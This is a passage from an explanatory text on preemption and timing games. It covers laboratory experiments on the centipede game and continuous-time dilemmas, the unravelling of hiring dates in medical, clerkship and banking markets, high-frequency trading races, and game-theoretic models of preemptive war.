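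*A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) notes that in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments by Russell Cooper and his colleagues, cooperation declined fairly steadily over the rounds, and some remained in the last one. A pure reputation model predicts a more abrupt collapse.

### Chess players

Chess players are practised at thinking several moves ahead. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had highly ranked chess players play the centipede game, and 69 per cent stopped it at the first move, including every Grandmaster.

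Palacios-Huerta and Volij then mixed chess players and students in a laboratory. Chess players quickly settled on stopping at once when they faced each other, but students did not. When students faced chess players, games ended at the first move about ten times as often as when students faced other students. Facing a chess player changes what a student expects the rival to do without making the student much better at logic. This supports the view that choices in the centipede game depend on beliefs about the rival at least as much as on the ability to reason backward.

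Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) found the opposite in *Checkmate*. Their chess players, like students, almost never stopped at the first move, and none of the 16 Grandmasters stopped there.

Levitt and colleagues also gave the chess players a game that tests backward reasoning more directly. In one version of Race to 100, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who brings the total to 90 is sure to win, because the rival can reach only 91 to 99. The same is true of 80, 70 and so on down to 10, so the second player can always win. The winning plan works whatever the rival does, and players gain nothing by trusting each other.

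Many of the chess players solved this game, but whether they solved it did not predict how they played the centipede game. Levitt and colleagues conclude that the centipede game is not a useful test of backward induction. Someone who sees the solution may still pass because they expect the other player to pass.

The two studies leave it unclear how Grandmasters in general would play. Their results may conflict because a group of players will stop if they expect each other to stop and pass if they expect each other to pass. But neither study measured those expectations in a way that would settle the matter.

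### Practice and higher stakes

In *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015), Cox and James had subjects play ten rounds of each version of the game against changing opponents. These subjects shifted somewhat faster than those in the original experiment towards taking at the first opportunity.

Larger rewards can have a similar effect. James Parco, Amnon Rapoport and William Stein found that higher stakes made subjects in a three-player centipede game more likely to learn to take early. With three players, each has two opponents who might take first, so this result may not carry over fully to two players.

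In repeated prisoner's dilemmas with separate rounds, people also learn to defect earlier. In the experiments that Friedman and Oprea review, subjects played a series of ten-round games. After some practice, most cooperated in the early rounds, began to defect around the fifth and rarely cooperated after the eighth, so cooperation unravelled only partway back to the first round.

### Why fast reactions make waiting safer

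Taking ends the centipede game, but in other games the rival can respond to the first move, so the gain from moving first lasts only until the rival reacts. A faster reaction makes preemption less profitable.

Friedman and Oprea tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which pairs of students could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time during a 60-second period. Two players who cooperated throughout earned 10 points each. Each would have liked to defect shortly before the other, so choosing when to stop cooperating was a timing contest. In other sessions, players could switch only at eight steps, or could choose only once.

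When players could switch at any time, the median pair cooperated for 89 per cent of the period. This fell to 25 per cent when the period was divided into eight steps, and to zero when players made a single choice. In later sessions with between 2 and 60 steps, cooperation rose steadily with the number of steps. At one step per second, it was almost as high as when players could switch at any time.

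Friedman and Oprea explain this with an argument by Roy Radner. Suppose each player earns at a rate of 10 points per period while both cooperate and 4 while both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 14 and the victim 0. A player who intends to cooperate to the end, but whose rival defects first, earns 0 instead of 4 until they react. They have also missed the chance to earn 14 instead of 10 by defecting first. Compared with the best possible timing, the player loses 8 points multiplied by the reaction time as a share of the period.

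The students typically reacted in about 0.6 seconds, or 1 per cent of the period, so they lost only 0.08 points by waiting too long. With eight steps, the same mistake lost a player a full point. When reactions are fast, a player loses about 2.9 points by defecting half a period before the rival would have, because the players then spend that time punishing each other. A player who is unsure of the rival's plans therefore does much better to defect too late than too early.

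Cooperating to the end is an ε-equilibrium with a very small ε, but not an exact equilibrium, since each player could still gain by defecting just before the other. Most pairs who stopped cooperating did so with less than three seconds left.

### Three kinds of time in one entry game

Calford and Oprea tested this more directly with the market-entry game described earlier, in which two firms do best by entering together 24 seconds into the 60-second game. In theory, both enter at the start unless they can react instantly. If they can, any joint entry time up to 24 seconds can be an equilibrium, and Simon and Stinchcombe's theory favours the latest of these.

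The instructions reproduced in Calford and Oprea's (2017) *Supplement to "Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty"* include an example in which one player enters at 10 seconds and the other at 14. The first earns about 45 points and the second about 26. If both had entered at 10 seconds, each would have earned about 31.

No human can react instantly, so Calford and Oprea stopped the clock for five seconds whenever somebody entered. If the other player entered during the pause, the software treated the two entries as simultaneous. In other sessions the clock kept running, and the game lasted 10, 60 or 280 seconds. Students took about half a second to react whatever the length of the game, so their reaction time took up a smaller share of a longer game. Calford reports that 274 students each played 30 rounds against changing opponents.

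The table gives all times as a share of the game's length. The third column shows when entering immediately becomes better than waiting, if a player thinks the rival is equally likely to enter now or to wait for the best joint time.

| Version | Equilibrium entry time | Entering now becomes the better bet at | Median entry time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dates | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| 10 seconds, clock keeps running | 0 | 0 | 2% |
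| 60 seconds, clock keeps running | 0 | 20% | 19% |
| 280 seconds, clock keeps running | 0 | 31% | 33% |
| 60 seconds, clock stops after entry | anywhere from 0 to 40% | 40% | 39% |

Backward induction predicted behaviour very well with separate dates, where almost everyone entered at the first opportunity. It also did well in the 10-second game but failed badly in the two slower games with a running clock. The theory predicts the same behaviour whether the reaction time is 5 per cent of the game or 0.2 per cent, but the students' behaviour changed smoothly from one to the other.

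The students' choices are close to what sensible players would do if they had little idea what the rival was planning. Calford and Oprea find that a rule called minimax regret fits the choices even better. For each possible entry time, a player works out the most they could regret choosing it, then picks the time for which that regret is smallest. A player who enters early may regret giving up a long and profitable wait, and one who enters late may regret letting the rival go first. When reactions are fast, a player who goes second loses little, so the rule favours waiting.

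Calford and Oprea adopted minimax regret after seeing their main results, so its close fit there is weak evidence. But they also ran versions in which they cut the profit from being alone in the market by about two thirds. Backward induction still predicts immediate entry with separate dates, while minimax regret predicts entry after 20 per cent of the game, which is about when the median student entered. Backward induction's success with separate dates in the main experiment therefore depended on a large reward for going first. Minimax regret also gave accurate predictions for Friedman and Oprea's prisoner's dilemma.

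Students in the slower games did not move towards immediate entry over thirty rounds of practice. One reason may be that they learned little about patient rivals. A student who always enters at 20 per cent finds out how often others enter before then, but never sees how long the rest would have waited. The student therefore can't rule out a much more patient rival, and might regret entering early against one.

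### A known or a random end

Players who do not know when a game will end have no last moment from which to reason backward. Pedro Dal Bó found in 2005 that people playing a prisoner's dilemma in separate rounds cooperate more when the end is random than when it is known, as the theory predicts.

In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (2015), Bigoni, Casari and colleagues tested whether this also holds when players can react quickly. Their 240 subjects, mostly students in Bologna, could switch between cooperating and defecting about six times a second. Some played games that always lasted 60 or 20 seconds, while others played games that ended at random, after an average of 60 or 20 seconds.

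In the longer games, players cooperated about two thirds of the time whether the end was known or random. In the shorter games, they cooperated 63 per cent of the time when they knew the end and 52 per cent when they didn't. A known deadline therefore did not reduce cooperation in either case.

Players did defect as a known end approached, but they learned to defect later. In the 60-second games, cooperation broke down on average 17.7 seconds before the end in the first six games and 7.1 seconds before it in the last five. In the 20-second games, the figure fell from 7.4 to 3.8 seconds. In games with separate rounds, players learn to defect earlier with practice.

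Bigoni and colleagues think the difference between known and random ends comes from what players learn. Some random games end within a few seconds, before the victim of a defection has much time to punish it. Defecting then looks profitable, so players take longer to learn that cooperation usually earns more. To check this, they ran further sessions with the same mixture of short and long games, but told players in advance how long each game would last. Cooperation was 57 per cent, between the levels for fixed and random 20-second games, so both the varying lengths and the uncertainty about them seem to matter.

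### Where reaction speed does not help

Larger groups benefit less from fast reactions. *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-Goods Experiment* (Oprea, Charness and Friedman, 2014) studied groups of four who decided how much to contribute to a common fund, either at any time during ten minutes or at only ten points. Continuous time had a much weaker effect than in simpler games, apparently because the players had trouble coordinating. A player in a two-person game can punish the other by withdrawing cooperation, but in a group of four this also hurts the two who did nothing wrong.

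Fast reactions don't help if the first move leaves nothing to respond to. In *Continuous vs. Discrete Time*, a blog post about the entry experiment, Calford suggests that models with instant reactions should suit high-frequency trading, where computers respond in a fraction of a second. Whether they do depends on what the traders are competing for. If two firms are holding their prices high, each can match a cut almost immediately, so neither gains much by cutting first. But if both want the same mispriced share, the first to buy it gets the whole profit, however quickly the other reacts. Anderson and colleagues' investment experiment was of this second kind, and the students in it raced harder with practice.

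## Hiring and trading races and the rules meant to stop them

In some hiring and trading markets, people gain by acting slightly earlier than their rivals. Hospitals can sign up medical students at any time before they graduate, even though the students cannot start work until then. Share traders may all see the same news at once, but an exchange fills the order that reaches it first. The organisers of these markets have tried several ways to remove the incentive to act early.

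### How hiring dates move earlier

Suppose two hospitals want the same student, who is equally likely to prefer either one. Hiring the student in the final year is worth 100 to a hospital. Hiring a year earlier is worth only 80 on average, because the hospital knows less then. A hospital that misses out hires someone else, worth 40.

If both hospitals make offers in the final year, each has an even chance of getting the student and can expect 70. But if one makes an offer a year early and demands an immediate answer, the student may not dare to refuse. That hospital then gets 80 and the other gets 40. If both make early offers, each can expect 60. Moving early is better whatever the rival does, so both hospitals move early and end up 10 worse off. Once early offers are normal, the hospitals have the same reason to move earlier still, as in the pot example.

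Roth and Xing (1994), in *Jumping the Gun*, traced this process in several dozen markets and divided it into four stages. Employers first make offers a little earlier each year, until they can hardly tell the candidates apart. An association then bans offers before a set date. If the ban fails or causes too much chaos, the market may adopt a central match, which assigns candidates to employers all at once. In the last stage, employers start recruiting before the match, often through summer internships. Few of the markets went through all four stages.

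Appointments to American medical internships began moving earlier around 1900, and by 1944 students were arranging them two years before graduation. In 1945 the medical schools began to withhold information about students until a set date. This worked, and appointments moved later, first to the third year of medical school and then to the fourth.

But the race continued in the days after the set date. A student with an offer from a second-choice hospital wanted to wait to hear from the first choice, while the hospital wanted an answer before its other candidates had taken other posts. In 1945 hospitals had to keep offers open for ten days. By 1949 even twelve hours seemed too long, and the rules no longer set a minimum. Students and hospitals made hasty agreements and sometimes broke them. In 1952 they began using a voluntary central match, which still fills most first-year posts.

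### What a central match changes

In a match, applicants and hospitals interview each other as before, then send ranked lists to a clearing house. *The Effects of a Centralized Clearinghouse on Job Placement* (Niederle and Roth, 2007) describes the usual method. A computer sends each applicant to the first hospital on their list. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of posts, and rejects the rest, who go to the next hospital on their lists. A full hospital drops its lowest-ranked applicant if one it prefers arrives. The process stops when there are no more rejections.

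The result is stable, meaning no applicant and hospital would both prefer each other to what they got. An applicant who prefers some other hospital has already applied there, and that hospital filled its posts with people it ranked higher. Applicants also lose nothing by listing an unlikely first choice, because every hospital stays available until the process ends.

This makes it safer for students to refuse early offers. In the example, suppose students accept an early offer only from the hospital they prefer. A hospital that moves early then gets 80 half the time and 40 otherwise, or 60 on average, while one that waits gets 70. The hospital's gain from moving early came entirely from students who would rather have gone elsewhere.

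In the late 1960s, regions of Britain's National Health Service each designed their own match, which created a natural experiment. Roth and Xing report that the stable matches in Edinburgh and Cardiff stopped early hiring. Birmingham, Newcastle and Sheffield used methods that often produced unstable results, and abandoned them after hospitals and students had arranged up to 80 per cent of posts in advance. But two small matches in Cambridge and London survived without stability, so it is not the whole explanation. Roth suggested that people in these small markets had to keep dealing with each other, which discouraged side deals.

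### A match that collapsed

American gastroenterologists had a stable match from 1986, but it failed. Niederle and Roth (2003), in *Unraveling Reduces Mobility in a Labor Market*, trace the collapse to a plan to train fewer gastroenterologists. The profession set out to cut training posts by 25 to 50 per cent over five years and added a year to the training. The number of applicants fell even faster than the number of posts.

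| Year of match | Posts in the match | Applicants per post | Share of advertised posts withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 337 | 1.3 | 4% |
| 1996 | 298 | 0.9 | 5% |
| 1997 | 213 | 1.1 | 16% |
| 1998 | 99 | 1.5 | 44% |
| 1999 | 14 | not reported | 60% |

In 1996 a quarter of the posts in the match went unfilled. The next year, many hospitals hired before the match because they feared missing out on applicants. As these hospitals left, applicants had fewer posts to wait for in the match, and by 2000 it had ended. Hospitals eventually hired almost a year earlier than they had under the match. They rarely kept offers open for more than two weeks, so many applicants had to accept a post before they had finished their interviews.

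Many hospitals wanted the match back but feared that their competitors would keep hiring early. Niederle and Roth proposed letting applicants who had accepted an early offer withdraw and enter the match. American graduate schools have a similar rule, under which acceptances before 15 April are not binding. The professional organisations adopted the proposal, and most hospitals waited for the new match in 2006. The 2026 match filled 755 of 759 posts, according to *2026 gastroenterology fellowship match* from Becker's ASC.

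### Judges and private equity firms

Federal judges in the United States, who hire law graduates as clerks, have repeatedly tried setting dates for hiring without adopting a centralized match. In the 1950s they hired students at the end of law school, but by the late 1980s they were hiring them midway through the second of three years. For 1990, most of the regional appeals courts agreed to make no offers before noon on 1 May, and judges then settled on keeping offers open for one hour.

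A few judges called early. The students they called then phoned the judges they preferred, which set off more early offers. At the appeals court in Washington, almost all the hiring was over by 12.15. In a later survey of appeals judges, 52 of the 65 who answered the question had wanted to interview someone who had already taken a clerkship before noon.

A later plan also collapsed. In 2013 its organisers moved the first application date from 19 August to 28 June, Above the Law (2013) reported. The legal recruitment association NALP later announced that the plan had effectively ended. Judges revived it for students who entered law school in 2017, with no hiring until after their second year.

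In 2026, judges who followed the federal law clerk hiring plan could accept applications from noon on 8 June, contact applicants a day later and interview them from 10 June. They had to keep offers open for at least 24 hours. Lat (2026) explains in *Supreme Court Clerk Hiring Watch* that the organisers had added a day between contact and interviews because the earlier timetable caused a scramble. Most participating judges are liberal or were appointed by Democratic presidents, so an applicant can still get an earlier offer from a judge who doesn't follow the plan. The plan also doesn't cover people who have already graduated.

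Private equity firms, which buy and run companies with investors' money, have raced to hire junior bankers. In 2010 they typically approached the bankers about 11 months into their jobs. By August 2022 they were approaching them within the first month, for jobs that started in 2024. American Banker's *Private equity's race to poach junior bankers finds its limit* reports that many of the new bankers had no completed deal to discuss in an interview, and held off. Some prominent firms could not fill their posts. Moving first no longer gave firms an advantage, as is the case before T1.

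The banks had only occasionally tried to limit this recruiting, partly because private equity firms are among their biggest clients. In 2025 JPMorgan told its new graduates that it would dismiss anyone who accepted a future job elsewhere within their first 18 months. Banking Dive reported that Apollo and General Atlantic, two large private equity firms, then cancelled that year's recruiting. Goldman Sachs planned to make junior bankers confirm every three months that they had no other job lined up.

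The pause lasted about half a year. In January 2026, private equity firms told junior bankers on a Sunday evening to come to interviews the next day, according to Private Equity Wire. By 9 pm, one candidate had accepted a job that would start 20 months later. JPMorgan's threat had delayed the race, but the bankers were still well within their first 18 months.

In October 2026 the bank Citi cut its junior programme from three years to two to try to make staying more attractive (Rogelberg 2026, *Citi shortens its analyst program to two years*).

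### Three reasons to hire early

Employers may hire early because they fear losing a candidate to a rival, because they want to avoid uncertainty, or because a short-lived offer lets them hire someone who would otherwise go elsewhere. Only the first reason makes early hiring preemption in the strict sense.

A student who might turn out excellent or mediocre may accept a decent job now to avoid the risk of a bad one later, and the employer avoids the risk of an empty post. Both can gain from this insurance even if no rival is about to act. In models by Hao Li, Sherwin Rosen and Wing Suen, markets that hire early for this reason remain competitive, which suggests that employers would recruit as widely as before.

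Niederle and Roth tested this prediction with records of more than 9,000 gastroenterologists. The share who changed hospitals when they began specialist training was 8 percentage points higher in the match years than before, and fell by 7 points after the match collapsed. The same doctors' earlier moves, from medical school to their previous post, showed no such pattern, so the match had not simply attracted more mobile people. Early hiring therefore seems to have narrowed the market, contrary to the insurance models. But the data cover only three years after the collapse, and the drop in moves between cities was too small to rule out chance. Some hospitals and applicants may still have wanted insurance.

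Short-lived offers can make an employer move early even if all its rivals are certain to wait. If every student in the example preferred hospital A, hospital B would get 40 by waiting and 80 by making an early offer that a student was afraid to refuse. Hospital A would be happy to wait, but once B moves early, A has to respond or risk losing candidates. Alex Kozinski, an appeals judge in California, defended early offers because they help employers in B's position. He argued that fixed hiring dates favor judges who have prestige or are close to the best law schools, and take a bargaining tool away from the rest.

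*Market Culture*, by Niederle and Roth, surveys a dozen markets and finds that very early hiring occurs where employers may demand immediate answers and candidates may not back out after accepting. Because these markets differ in many other ways, Niederle and Roth also ran laboratory experiments, in which this combination of rules produced wasteful early hiring. The experiments show that the rules matter, but they cannot fully separate the effect of short-lived offers from that of employers' fear of losing candidates to rivals, because a rival's early offer is a threat only if the candidate cannot wait or withdraw.

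The speed of the response is better evidence of fear, because a firm that wanted only insurance would have no reason to act within hours of a competitor. Judges and students began moving before noon in 1990 because others had. In private equity, eFinancialCareers reports that once one leading firm starts interviewing, all the others do too.

Fixed pay does not explain early hiring either. Large law firms compete on salary, and those on Wall Street raised starting pay by 58 per cent in 1968. Yet by the mid-1980s some students had offers of summer jobs at law firms before starting law school. Roth (2012), in *Marketplace Institutions Related to the Timing of Transactions*, uses this market to argue that competitive pay does not prevent unravelling.

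### How a tiny speed advantage wins a trade

On most stock exchanges, traders post prices at which they are willing to buy or sell, and the exchange processes incoming messages one at a time. Suppose a trader offers to sell a share at $100.00, and public news then raises its value to $100.05. The seller rushes to cancel the offer, while other traders rush to buy. If a buyer's message arrives first, even by a billionth of a second, the buyer gains 5 cents at the seller's expense, although the seller saw the news at the same moment as everyone else.

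*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) models how trading races affect ordinary investors. Suppose 100 investors an hour each trade one share, and news changes the share's value by 5.5 cents ten times an hour. A fast trader can post prices or try to trade at prices others have posted before they can update them. The trader who posts prices earns a margin of h cents from each investor. Each piece of news creates a race for 5.5 − h cents.

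With N equally fast traders, the one who posted the price loses the race with probability (N − 1)/N, and each of the others wins it with probability 1/N. The two roles must be equally profitable, or traders would switch:

100h − 10(5.5 − h)(N − 1)/N = 10(5.5 − h)/N

This simplifies to 100h = 10(5.5 − h), so h is 0.5 cents, however many fast traders there are. Investors pay 50 cents an hour in total. With ten fast traders, each earns 5 cents an hour before equipment costs, whichever role they choose. New traders join until the cost of being fast uses up the profit. As in Fudenberg and Tirole's adoption race, players earn the same in both roles and spend the gains from leading on competing to be first.

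Budish and colleagues measured the race using a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York, both of which track the S&P 500 share index. The two prices move together almost perfectly over an hour but hardly at all within a millisecond, so a trader who sees one change can briefly profit from the other. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011. As their model predicts, competition made traders faster but barely changed the profit from each opportunity.

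Traders spend heavily to gain these fractions of a second. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, describes a private cable that cost 300 million dollars and cut the round-trip time between New York and Chicago by about three thousandths of a second.

### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval and then process them together in an auction with a single price. They suggested an interval of one second in a 2013 draft and a tenth of a second in the published article.

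If the news in the example arrives early in an interval, the seller has time to cancel, and a trader gains nothing by arriving slightly before a rival. If it arrives so late that only the fastest traders can react, several of them compete to buy the share at 100.00. Their bids push the price towards 100.05, so the seller receives most of the 5 cents. With an interval of a tenth of a second and a speed advantage of a ten-thousandth of a second, only one piece of news in a thousand arrives that late. Batching therefore leaves a small race at the end of each interval, but traders have little to gain from winning it.

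Defenders of high-frequency trading argue that it makes prices more accurate and trading easier. Even if this is true, it doesn't necessarily justify the race, since computers can also lower the cost of posting prices in a batch auction. But the benefit of ending the race depends on how much the race costs investors, which can't be measured from ordinary trading records because they leave out the traders who lost.

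Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill later obtained London Stock Exchange records that include failed attempts. For shares in the FTSE 100 index, they found about one race a minute per share. A typical race lasted between five and ten millionths of a second, and races made up about a fifth of trading volume. The average prize was tiny, but they estimate that races cost investors around 5 billion dollars a year in stock markets worldwide, and that ending them would cut investors' trading costs by about 17 per cent. They counted the races directly but had to estimate the savings, because the exchange had not tried batching.

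### What each remedy does to the payoffs

The table applies the hiring remedies to the two hospitals. L and F are the payoffs when only one hospital makes an early offer, and the last two columns give M at the early and late dates.

| Rule | L | F | M, both early | M, both wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| Set date, with a penalty of 15 for moving early | 65 | 40 | 45 | 70 |
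| Set date, with a penalty of 25 | 55 | 40 | 35 | 70 |
| Match, if students dare not refuse early offers | 80 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| Match, if students hold out for the hospital they prefer | 60 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Match, with a right to withdraw from early acceptances | 60 | 70 | 60 | 70 |

A penalty of 15 is enough to make a hospital wait if it expects its rival to wait too. If it expects the rival to move early, it gets 45 by moving early too and only 40 by waiting. A moderate penalty therefore works only as long as the players trust each other, which fits what happened to the judges in 1990. A penalty of 25 makes waiting better whatever the rival does, but somebody has to be able to impose it. Nobody could discipline a judge who called early, whereas the medical schools of 1945 could withhold the information that hospitals needed.

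Setting a date also doesn't prevent a rush on that date. If a hospital that loses its first choice then finds its other candidates gone, the joint payoff from waiting falls below 70, and moving early becomes more tempting. A match prevents this by processing all the offers at once.

The right to withdraw lowers L because an early offer no longer secures a student who prefers the other hospital. It also raises F because a hospital that waits can still get that student. Each hospital then does better to wait whatever its rival does, so it doesn't need to trust its rival to wait. This may be why the gastroenterologists could restart their match after years of early hiring. The right to withdraw also discourages early hiring done as insurance, since a student who turns out to be excellent can leave. We therefore can't tell from the remedy's success which motive caused the early hiring.

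Batching leaves the prize in place but makes almost every race a tie, and the traders then bid against each other in an auction that brings their joint payoff close to zero. The money goes to whoever posted the price, and competition passes it on to investors through smaller margins. In a hiring match, the employers and candidates themselves keep the gains from waiting.

The remedies also differ in who has a reason to adopt them. Most gastroenterology programmes lost from early hiring and wanted it to end. Judges who need early offers in order to compete have reason to oppose a match. Exchanges have even less reason to introduce batching, because they make their money from selling data and speed, according to the investment firm a16z crypto's summary of a talk by Budish.

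## Preemptive attack

Hospitals can agree on a hiring date and an exchange can change its trading rules, but two hostile states have no higher authority to govern them. The state that moves second may also lose the means to respond. Fear of a surprise attack can therefore give both states a reason to strike first, even when both prefer peace.

### A modest temptation and a modest suspicion

Schelling (1980), in a book chapter based on his 1958 paper, imagines a man who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling asks whether such fears can build on each other when both people calculate correctly.

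Suppose peace is worth 1 to each of two states. If only one attacks, the attacker gets L = 0.5 and the victim gets F = −0.5. If both attack at once, each gets M = 0. Each state prefers peace to attacking alone, so neither would attack if it were sure the other wouldn't. But a state that expects an attack should attack too, because M is greater than F. In this game the states choose whether to attack, rather than when to move as in the running example.

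Now suppose B has a known 20 per cent chance of attacking even if it decides not to, perhaps through an accident or a leader's irrationality. A expects 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 from attacking and (0.8 × 1) − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.7 from waiting, so A waits. More generally, let h be what a surprise attack gains the attacker and costs the victim, and let P be B's chance of attacking. A should wait if

(1 − P) − Ph > (1 − P)h

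which simplifies to P < 1 − h. In the example, the limit is 50 per cent.

If both states' chances are below the limit, both wait, because each can work out that the other has no reason to strike in self-defence. If B's chance is 60 per cent, A gets 0.2 by attacking and 0.1 by waiting, so A attacks. B foresees this and attacks too, and both get 0. Suspicion that both sides can see therefore either adds nothing to the original risk or makes war certain.

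A would have done better in the second case if its forces had been less able to achieve surprise. If A's attacks achieved surprise less than half the time, and otherwise led to an even fight worth 0, A would prefer to wait, and B could safely wait too. Schelling concludes that a state may gain by visibly reducing its own ability to surprise its enemy, or by paying to improve the enemy's warning system.

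These results rely on Schelling's assumption that two states will choose peace if both can see that it is the best outcome for each. Both attacking is also an equilibrium, even if neither state would attack by mistake. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to coordinate on peace if coordination were their only problem, since they can talk. But talk alone may not be very reassuring, because a state that planned to attack would also promise peace. Attacking gets it 0.5 if its rival waits and 0 if its rival also attacks.

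### How false alarms feed fear

Fear can build gradually if each side becomes more likely to attack as the other does. Nervous people with guns behave like this, and Schelling shows that states with imperfect warning systems can too. Officers who demand less evidence before retaliating will miss fewer real attacks but launch more attacks by mistake. When the danger rises, a careful government may accept more false alarms. This increases the danger to its rival, which then has a reason to do the same.

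Suppose each side starts with a 5 per cent chance of attacking, and adds half a percentage point for every point of the other's chance. Each side's chance rises to 7.5 per cent, then 8.75, and settles at 10. If each side adds 1.2 points instead, that chance rises to 11 per cent, then 18 and 27, and keeps growing until war is certain.

The two states' fears stop growing if the product of their reaction rates is less than 1. A jumpy state with a rate of 1.5 can therefore face a calm one with a rate of 0.5 without their fears escalating endlessly, although the jumpy state's chance of attacking still settles at 50 per cent and the calm one's at 30 per cent.

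Both sides would gain if both made their warning systems less sensitive, but an agreement to do so is hard to check because sensitivity depends partly on how long officers would wait to be sure in a future crisis. Schelling puts more hope in protecting the weapons each side would use to retaliate. A state that can strike back after an attack has less need to act on a doubtful warning, and its rival has less to gain by attacking. By this reasoning, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving one.

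### Doubt about what the other side wants

In Schelling's first model, each side knows how likely the other is to attack without good reason. Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) instead assumes that each side knows its own preferences but only the range of preferences the other might have. The model is about acquiring weapons, but the reasoning also applies to attack.

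Suppose again that a state that waits while its rival attacks does 0.5 worse than if it had attacked too. Each state privately knows how much it would lose by attacking a rival that waits. For one state in ten this loss is negative, so it attacks whatever it expects its rival to do. A state with a small loss then attacks in case its rival is one of these. This makes an attack more likely, so states with slightly larger losses attack too, and so on.

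If the losses are evenly spread between −0.05 and 0.45, the share of states that attack grows in successive steps from 10 per cent to 21, 37, 68 and then 100 per cent. If they are evenly spread between −0.2 and 1.8, one state in ten still attacks regardless, but fewer states are close to changing their minds, so fear spreads less and the share settles at about 14 per cent.

Baliga and Sjöström likewise find conditions under which an arms race is certain, although both sides almost always prefer that neither arms. They also find that if committed aggressors are rare enough, talking beforehand can make an arms race very unlikely. This partly supports Fearon's confidence in communication, even when each side has private information.

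Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel's *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2010) studies two states that assess the same situation slightly differently, so that neither is sure how it looks to the other. In a one-off game like Schelling's, even tiny differences can make each state act as if its rival were equally likely to attack or wait. Peace then survives only if h is below 0.5, whereas states that trusted each other completely could keep it for any h below 1.

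In this setting, weapons make it more dangerous both to attack an armed rival and to wait while one attacks. Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that larger arsenals on both sides always help to deter war if the states share the same information, but can make peace harder to sustain if their assessments differ.

### How a first-strike advantage narrows the room for a bargain

States usually have something to bargain over, such as territory. Fearon therefore asks when a first-strike advantage would leave them with no peaceful settlement that both would keep.

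Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 1 to each, and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A will keep to a settlement only if A's share of the territory is at least its chance of winning when it strikes first, minus 0.1. B will keep to it only if A's share is no more than A's chance of winning when B strikes first, plus 0.1.

| A's chance of winning if A strikes first | A's chance of winning if B strikes first | Shares for A that both sides would accept |
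|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| 55% | 45% | 45% to 55% |
| 60% | 40% | exactly 50% |
| 65% | 35% | none |

The range disappears when the difference between A's two chances of winning exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. In the last row, both would still prefer an equal split to fighting, but each would break the agreement to strike first. This situation is harsher than Schelling's because each state prefers a successful surprise attack to peace.

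Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been this large. European leaders in 1914 apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. Smaller advantages still matter because they leave less room for a settlement when states are bluffing or the thing in dispute is hard to divide.

Some military advantages for the attacker don't have this effect. If new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely but don't improve the odds for whoever strikes first, states that care most about survival may become more cautious.

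### Preemption and prevention

An attack is preemptive if the attacker believes the other side is about to attack, and preventive if the attacker believes the balance of power will shift against it. A preventive attacker may expect years of peace if it holds back, but fears the terms it will have to accept later.

Suppose the disputed territory is worth 1 a year forever. Under Fearon's method of discounting, with each year worth 90 per cent of the one before, the total is 10. B has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today, but only a 30 per cent chance from next year on. War would cost B 2. By attacking now, B expects 7 − 2 = 5. If B waits, A can offer it the whole territory this year, but will later leave it only 0.1 a year, just enough to keep B from going to war. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9 to B. A would like to promise B a larger future share, but cannot bind itself to keep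 the promise.

Fearon considers preventive motives more common than preemptive ones, and quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Powell (2006) argues that the two kinds of war share a mechanism, in which a large, rapid shift in power can make a bargain impossible to keep. In a preemptive war, striking first causes the shift. The distinction still matters for policy, because better warning systems can reduce the fear of a surprise attack but do little to reassure a state that expects to decline.

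### How often preemptive wars happen

Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) looked for preemptive wars among 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980. Reiter counted a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. Only three qualified: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and the Six-Day War between Israel and its neighbours in 1967.

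Reiter's explanation is that striking first does political damage. In October 1973, Israel's leaders learned hours in advance that Egypt and Syria would attack, but decided not to strike first, largely to avoid losing American support. In timing-game notation, this damage lowers L. A more general reason, according to Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, is that the advantage of striking first rarely outweighs the losses from war.

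Lindley (2006), in *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, estimates that between 19 and 33 per cent of 79 major wars since the Napoleonic Wars were preemptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29 per cent. This is much higher than Reiter's 3 in 67, or about 4 per cent, but the two figures are compatible if most of the wars Lindley counted were preventive.

A better reply to Reiter is that a first-strike advantage can help cause a war without being its main cause. In 1904, Japan's leaders knew that their army was stronger than Russia believed. Revealing how they planned to win might have persuaded Russia to compromise, but it would also have reduced the advantage of attacking first. Fearon uses this case to show how secrecy can keep two sides from finding a bargain. Reiter's criterion would not capture this effect, because fear of an imminent Russian attack was not Japan's main reason for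 attacking.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) finds mixed support for the idea that military advantages for the attacker make wars more likely. A low count of preemptive wars is hard to interpret because governments that fear a surprise attack take precautions against it. The historical record is good evidence against the view that mutual fear regularly leads peaceful states into war, but weaker evidence of how a crisis would unfold between two states whose nuclear weapons were exposed to a first strike.

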